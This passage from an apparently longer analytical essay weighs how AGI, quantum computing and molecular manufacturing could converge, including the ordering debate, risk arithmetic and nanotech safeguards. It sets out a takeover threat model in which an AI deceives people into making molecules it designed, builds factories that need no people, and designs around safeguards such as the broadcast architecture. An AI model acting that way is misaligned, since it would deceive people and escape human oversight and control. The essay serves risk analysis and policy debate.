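The main objection is that knowledge alone is seldom enough to build such weapons. Much of the skill in laboratory work is difficult to learn from written instructions. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists and tried for years to make weapons of mass destruction. Its worst attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed far fewer people than the group had hoped.

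The HAWK result shows how AI could weaken this protection. The researcher who supervised Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. One of Mitre and Predd's five problems is AI that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August 2026 warning from more than 100 companies that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The companies expected AI to make advanced attacks cheaper and available to more people.

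Software is the easiest case, though, because an AI system can write and test it entirely on a computer. A physical weapon requires materials, equipment and many failed attempts, which give the police a chance to notice. A home nanofactory would remove much of this difficulty, so Joy's argument is considerably stronger if AGI and unrestricted molecular manufacturing are both widely available.

Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied later in 2000 that he had imagined the technology advancing rapidly while society stayed the same. They argued that people had restrained other dangerous technologies with laws, professional standards and public pressure. This is a fair criticism, but those methods usually work slowly, and work best when only a few organisations need watching. Some threats are also harder to defend against quickly.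 A software company can send a repair to a billion devices in days, but people cannot gain immunity to a new disease nearly as fast.

### An AI with its own factories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and good behavior in training does not guarantee that the system has the goals they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and people would compete for these resources and might try to turn the system off.

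Such a system would depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips. If it killed or disabled them too early, it would soon stop working. Yudkowsky has often used molecular nanotechnology as an example of how it could end this dependence. The AI would persuade or pay people to make molecules it had designed, without telling them what the molecules were for. Those molecules would help build better machines, and eventually the AI would control factories that needed no people. Yudkowsky and Soares point to living cells as proof that tiny self-copying factories are possible, and expect a superintelligence to design better ones.

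The weakest part of this story is how little experimentation it allows. AI-designed proteins often fail even to bind to their targets, and CBN's researchers learned from experiments which of two nearly equal bonds would break. The project would have to make and test thousands of parts in secret, and the hard materials in Drexler's designs would require tools that do not exist. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would learn far more from each experiment than people do and would choose designs whose behavior is easy to predict. This is plausible up to a point, but even a superintelligence could not extract information from data that does not contain it, and nobody knows how many measurements a first nanofactory would require.

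Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, made a different objection in 2022. He argued that AI good enough to win a war by inventing nanotechnology would not appear in an otherwise unchanged world. Earlier systems would already have transformed research or found simpler ways to overpower people. A secret laboratory would then have to be ahead of many other capable AI systems, some of which might be working for its opponents. This objection is stronger if AI improves gradually, because if one system jumps far ahead of the rest within weeks, there may be no comparable systems to oppose it.

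The larger argument does not depend on the nanotechnology story. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one example of what a superintelligence might do, and expect a real one to choose something people have not thought of. An AI could also gain power by breaking into computers, earning money or making itself indispensable to a government. Ordinary robots could eventually run the mines and power stations it needs, but they would take years to build in large numbers and would be easy to see, whereas small, fast molecular factories could be hidden. Molecular manufacturing might not be necessary for a takeover, but it would make one quicker and harder to stop.

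## Which should come first, and whether AGI alone would be enough

Nearly all the effects forecast for the convergence could happen without quantum computers, and many could happen more slowly without molecular manufacturing, but few could happen without AGI. The order of arrival also matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued since 2003 that superintelligence should come before molecular manufacturing, because it could help people handle the dangers of nanofactories. This is a good reason to avoid rushing molecular manufacturing, though it only weakly supports rushing superintelligence.

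### Removing one technology at a time

If physics ruled out large quantum computers, or governments banned them, a world with AGI and nanofactories would still look much like the full forecast. Machines could take over people's work and build copies of themselves, and nanorobots could repair the body. Codebreakers couldn't use Shor's algorithm, although AI has already found other weaknesses in present encryption. Chemists would also lack a way to check calculations on the most difficult molecules.

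Removing molecular manufacturing would make a much bigger difference. Robots from ordinary factories could still build more robots, so growth could be explosive, but the stock of machines would probably double in months or years instead of days or weeks. Respirocytes would be impossible, and medicine would have to rely on drugs and engineered cells. No government could turn stored designs into an arsenal within weeks. An AI trying to do without people would have to build mines, power stations and chip factories where people could see them.

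Without AGI, quantum computing and nanotechnology could be forecast almost separately, because quantum computers and nanofactories would do little for each other. A quantum computer could still break today's public-key encryption. Nanofactories, if people managed to develop them, could make cheap goods, medical devices and weapons. But most other work would need people, so economic growth would probably be modest.

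| Claimed effect | Without quantum computers | Without molecular manufacturing | Without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Survives | Survives, but more slowly | Mostly lost |
| Collapse of labour's share of income | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost |
| Nanorobots in the bloodstream | Survives | Lost | Survives if people can design them |
| Breaking public-key encryption | Uncertain, since AI may find other attacks | Survives | Survives |
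| Arsenals built in weeks | Survives | Mostly lost | Survives in part |
| AI takeover | Survives | Survives, but slower and easier to see | Mostly lost |

Aguirre argues that, without AGI, people could still use less general AI tools to develop the beneficial technologies they want from it. Protein design supports this, since specialised programs already do much of it. A nanofactory would be a harder test, because planning how to build one is the kind of open-ended work that distinguishes AGI from a good tool.

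### Would AGI develop the other two?

Critics can argue that predicting a convergence of AGI, quantum computing and molecular manufacturing is really one prediction, about AGI, just as a forecast in 1750 of steam engines, railways and steamships would really have been about steam engines. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing. If this is right, the other two technologies don't need a separate forecast, because whether they follow AGI depends only on whether they are possible.

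This objection is largely correct about causes, but it leaves out timing. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before one pulled passengers along a public railway. Railways also needed stronger boilers and better iron. AGI might similarly have to wait for tools and materials. Genewein and colleagues note that the form and scale of AGI's interfaces with the world will "matter greatly".

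Much of the power Bostrom expects superintelligence to have is physical. His essay lists very powerful computers, weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, self-copying space probes, and an end to ageing and disease, all as applications of molecular manufacturing. If molecular manufacturing proved impossible, a superintelligence would have to find another way to achieve each of these, and for some there might not be one.

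A newer calculation makes the same point with numbers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk of immediate universal death people alive today should accept in exchange for longer lives. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe, *x*, satisfied

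(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any chance below about 97 percent. If medicine could add only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left, the limit would fall to 33 percent. The AI could be equally intelligent in both cases. What changes is how much its medicine can do for the body. The calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe, so it is a poor guide for anyone who cares about them.

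Physical capabilities also determine how long people have to react. A thousandfold increase in the number of machines takes ten years if they double every year, but only 20 weeks if they double every two weeks. A legislature might pass several laws in ten years, but could easily spend 20 weeks on one hearing. AGI alone might be enough to transform society, but molecular manufacturing could determine whether institutions have time to adapt.

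### The case for superintelligence first

Whether nanotechnology or AI will come first is a "perennial question" that the Foresight Institute says its meetings have discussed since the first conference. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

The 2014 version relies on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, such as living with nuclear weapons, while a step risk comes with a single transition, such as creating the first superintelligence. Both are risks of an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

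Let *a* be the chance that the arrival of superintelligence causes such a catastrophe, and *n* the chance that molecular manufacturing does so if people have to manage it without help. If superintelligence comes first and then makes molecular manufacturing safe, the total risk is *a*. If molecular manufacturing comes first, people have to survive both transitions, and the total is

1 − (1 − n)(1 − a).

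If *a* is 10 percent and *n* is 5 percent, the total is 10 percent with superintelligence first and 14.5 percent with molecular manufacturing first.

Bostrom adds that by improving computers, nanotechnology would make superintelligence more dangerous when it later arrived. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of that part of the book, gives several reasons. AI would arrive sooner, and developers could build it by brute force without understanding it well. Small, careless groups could afford to compete. A new AI could immediately spread across a large stock of existing computers. If these effects raised *a* from 10 to 15 percent, the total risk with molecular manufacturing first would be about 19 percent.

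The argument assumes that someone will eventually build superintelligence, so refusing to build it only postpones the danger. Aguirre disagrees. If limits on AI computing could permanently prevent superintelligence, people would face only the 5 percent risk from molecular manufacturing. But nanofactories would make those limits hard to enforce, so a lasting ban on superintelligence would probably require strict control of nanofactories too.

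Another assumption is that a successful superintelligence would make molecular manufacturing safe. Bostrom's essay assumes that the superintelligence's designers have given it good goals. Even then, its obedience to its owners would not ensure safety if they wanted new weapons, or if several rival governments each had a superintelligence. And since Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, building the superintelligence first might separate the two transitions by only a few years.

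The claim about hardware is weaker than it was in 2014, because effective computing power is already growing fast without nanofactories. A sudden improvement in chips would still be dangerous if it let thousands of small groups train systems that only a few large companies can afford to train now.

The most damaging objection is that hurrying superintelligence leaves less time to make it safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, building superintelligence four and a half years sooner would raise *a* from 10 to 14.5 percent and cancel the whole benefit of the better order.

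The same paper puts existing state risks, such as nuclear war and asteroids, at about 0.003 percent a year, so they hardly justify any hurry. Dangerous new technologies matter more, and the paper uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to calculate a risk of about 8 percent this century from engineered pandemics and other new human-made dangers. Spread evenly over the century, that is still less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. On these very rough figures, another year of safety research would be worth the wait.

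*Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's doubt that waiting is so safe. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Something must usually prevent this, and it is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. Other dangers may therefore destroy civilisations before they build superintelligence. But the obstacle could equally lie in the past, for instance if life almost never begins.

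As of December 2026, superintelligence is likely to arrive first, whether or not it should, since AI is proving major theorems while mechanosynthesis has produced patterns of 18 carbon atoms. The remaining choice is mostly how fast to develop it. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The pause would also be a sensible time to decide whether to let the system design molecular tools.

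### Brain probes and a different route to AI

One kind of nanotechnology might make AI safer if it came early. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes to AGI. Programmers could build it from the ground up, as AI companies do now. They could copy some general principles of the brain, which Eth calls "neuromorphic" AGI. Or they could scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, which is called whole brain emulation.

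Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of these. It would be messier than AI built from the ground up, so it would be harder to give it chosen values, and it would not inherit a person's compassion as an emulation might. Research on the brain could lead to either emulation or brain-inspired AI, so trying to build an emulation might produce brain-inspired AI by accident.

Eth proposes developing probes small enough to record activity inside living brain cells. Much of the brain's processing happens within cells and at the junctions between them, so Eth thinks an emulation would need these measurements. Brain-inspired AI could probably do without them because its designers could fill any gaps with their own algorithms, so better probes would help emulation more.

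Bostrom objected that emulations would only postpone the problem, since someone would later build a more powerful AI from scratch. Eth replies that the emulations could help prepare for that AI. Emulations of carefully chosen people, running perhaps a thousand times faster than a biological brain, could do a thousand years of safety research in one year.

This depends on choosing the right people. Eth discusses economist Robin Hanson's picture of a society of emulations, in which companies copy whichever workers are most profitable. Competition could then push the emulations to neglect safety. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom have suggested that researchers could do without such probes by slicing preserved brains, scanning the slices with many electron microscopes and testing living neurons separately. If they are right, probes matter less to the outcome.

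Much of the argument is now outdated. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from text, code and practice, and owe little to detailed study of the brain. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Probes could still help if governments delayed AGI for decades, and ordinary nanotechnology might be enough to make them without a nanofactory.

### Slowing the dangerous and hastening the protective

Bostrom's arguments about order are examples of a broader policy called differential technological development, which Wikipedia's *Differential technological development* traces to a paper he published in 2002. The policy aims to slow technologies that add to existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. People can follow it without stopping progress altogether, but they need to know which technologies belong in each group.

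Post-quantum cryptography is probably the best example so far of developing a defense first. Researchers designed the new methods years before anyone could build a quantum computer able to break the old ones. This didn't require slowing quantum computing, and better encryption doesn't help an attacker build a quantum computer. The weak point has been slow adoption.

Nanofactories would be harder to monitor. At first, governments could watch for purchases of unusual molecular tools and precision microscopes, but this would become much less useful once a nanofactory could make its own parts and its owner no longer needed suppliers. Inspectors would then have to look for waste heat, chemical traces or the machines themselves. Sensors good enough to find a hidden nanofactory could also be used to spy on people, which may be why Umbrello and Baum could not decide whether molecular manufacturing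 would affect surveillance for better or worse.

For AI, the simplest protective step is to have more people work on safety. *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), notes by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, reports that Bostrom thought adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would be clearly good on balance. If 100 people already worked on safety and 10,000 on development, this would double safety research and increase development by 1 percent. However, some safety research also makes AI more useful, which weakens this reasoning. Training with human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, was important in turning language models into popular chatbots.

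Slowing dangerous work is usually harder than adding to protective work. Eth points out that many more people work on risky technologies than on safeguards, so one extra person makes a bigger difference working on safeguards. Calls to slow down can also make developers dismiss all warnings. If only the most careful developers stop, the work is left to less careful ones.

Slowing down can also delay preparation. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, describes an argument from Bostrom's book that society will prepare seriously only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier has less advanced tools and takes longer to succeed, which gives people more time to prepare. This matters little for AI, where the effort is already enormous. It is more relevant to molecular manufacturing, where a small, open programme could give regulators years of warning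 that a secret crash programme would not.

### Rules for molecular manufacturing, and an AI that could design around them

The Foresight Institute drafted its guidelines for molecular nanotechnology after a 1999 workshop in California and had reached a sixth version by 2006. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines say designers should make replicators depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature. Designers should also encrypt the replicators' instructions, so that a copying error scrambles the instructions instead of producing a slightly different machine that might evolve. The guidelines are voluntary and rely heavily on developers to regulate themselves.

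Ralph Merkle proposed a related safeguard, the broadcast architecture, which keeps the plans in an outside computer so that assemblers stop building when the computer stops sending instructions. In 2003 Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed that a single international programme develop nanofactories and distribute them with built-in limits on what they could make.

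These rules protect well against accidents, whether a person or an AI designs the machine. Either way, a machine that needs an artificial ingredient will run out of it outdoors. An AI could also apply the rules more consistently than people do, by checking every part of every design.

These safeguards offer much less protection against an AI that tries to get around them. The broadcast architecture puts control in the outside computer, which is where the AI would be. An AI able to design a replicator might also find a way to make the missing ingredient. Encryption could fail too, as the discoveries of 2026 suggest. Most importantly, a limit built into one nanofactory does not stop an AI from using other equipment to build a second nanofactory without that limit.

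Human reviewers could not easily solve this by inspecting designs. If an AI produced 10,000 designs a day and a reviewer could check ten, the job would need 1,000 reviewers, who might still miss a harmful function spread across several harmless-looking parts. It would be simpler to let the AI combine only blocks that people had already tested, but that would rule out many useful products and would work only if the AI had no other laboratory. The safety of molecular manufacturing would therefore depend heavily on AI safety and on who controls the equipment.

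### Is it worth working on now?

Few organisations have examined molecular manufacturing as a possible priority. The best-known review is Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), which the funder (now Coefficient Giving) called a "shallow investigation". It found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a form powerful enough to change society might take as little as a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. The three other experts interviewed expected it to take longer.

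Open Philanthropy thought molecular manufacturing would probably make new weapons much easier to develop and mass-produce. It was highly uncertain whether faster progress would do more good than harm, and doubted how useful policy research could be before scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible. Bostrom, however, said in his interview that faster progress would probably increase existential risk. He worried most about arms races and deliberately built replicators.

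The review also discussed a 2006 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. The academy's committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not think anyone could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of future systems. It recommended funding experiments that could test the ideas. CBN's recent work provides the kind of evidence that was missing.

Umbrello and Baum were somewhat more optimistic in 2018. They assessed the likely effects on each area of society and added them up. They expected benefits for wealth, the environment, nuclear disarmament and space travel, and harm from AI and from violence by individuals or small groups. The environmental benefits might be the largest, because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air could largely solve climate change. The total suggested a net benefit, but they did not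 consider it conclusive.

Their method leaves out possible interactions between the areas, as they acknowledge, which is a serious gap when judging convergence. For example, cheap solar panels could benefit the environment but also power far more AI computers, which could add to the danger from AI. Simply adding up the effects in each area would miss this connection.

In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Snodin made a "wild guess" that advanced nanotechnology had a 1 to 2 percent chance of arriving within a couple of decades if transformative AI did not come first. Because the effects could be so large and so few people were studying them, he tentatively suggested that two or three people should be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years. His estimate left out the possibility that AI would come first and speed up the work, which now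 looks considerably more important than the scenario he estimated.
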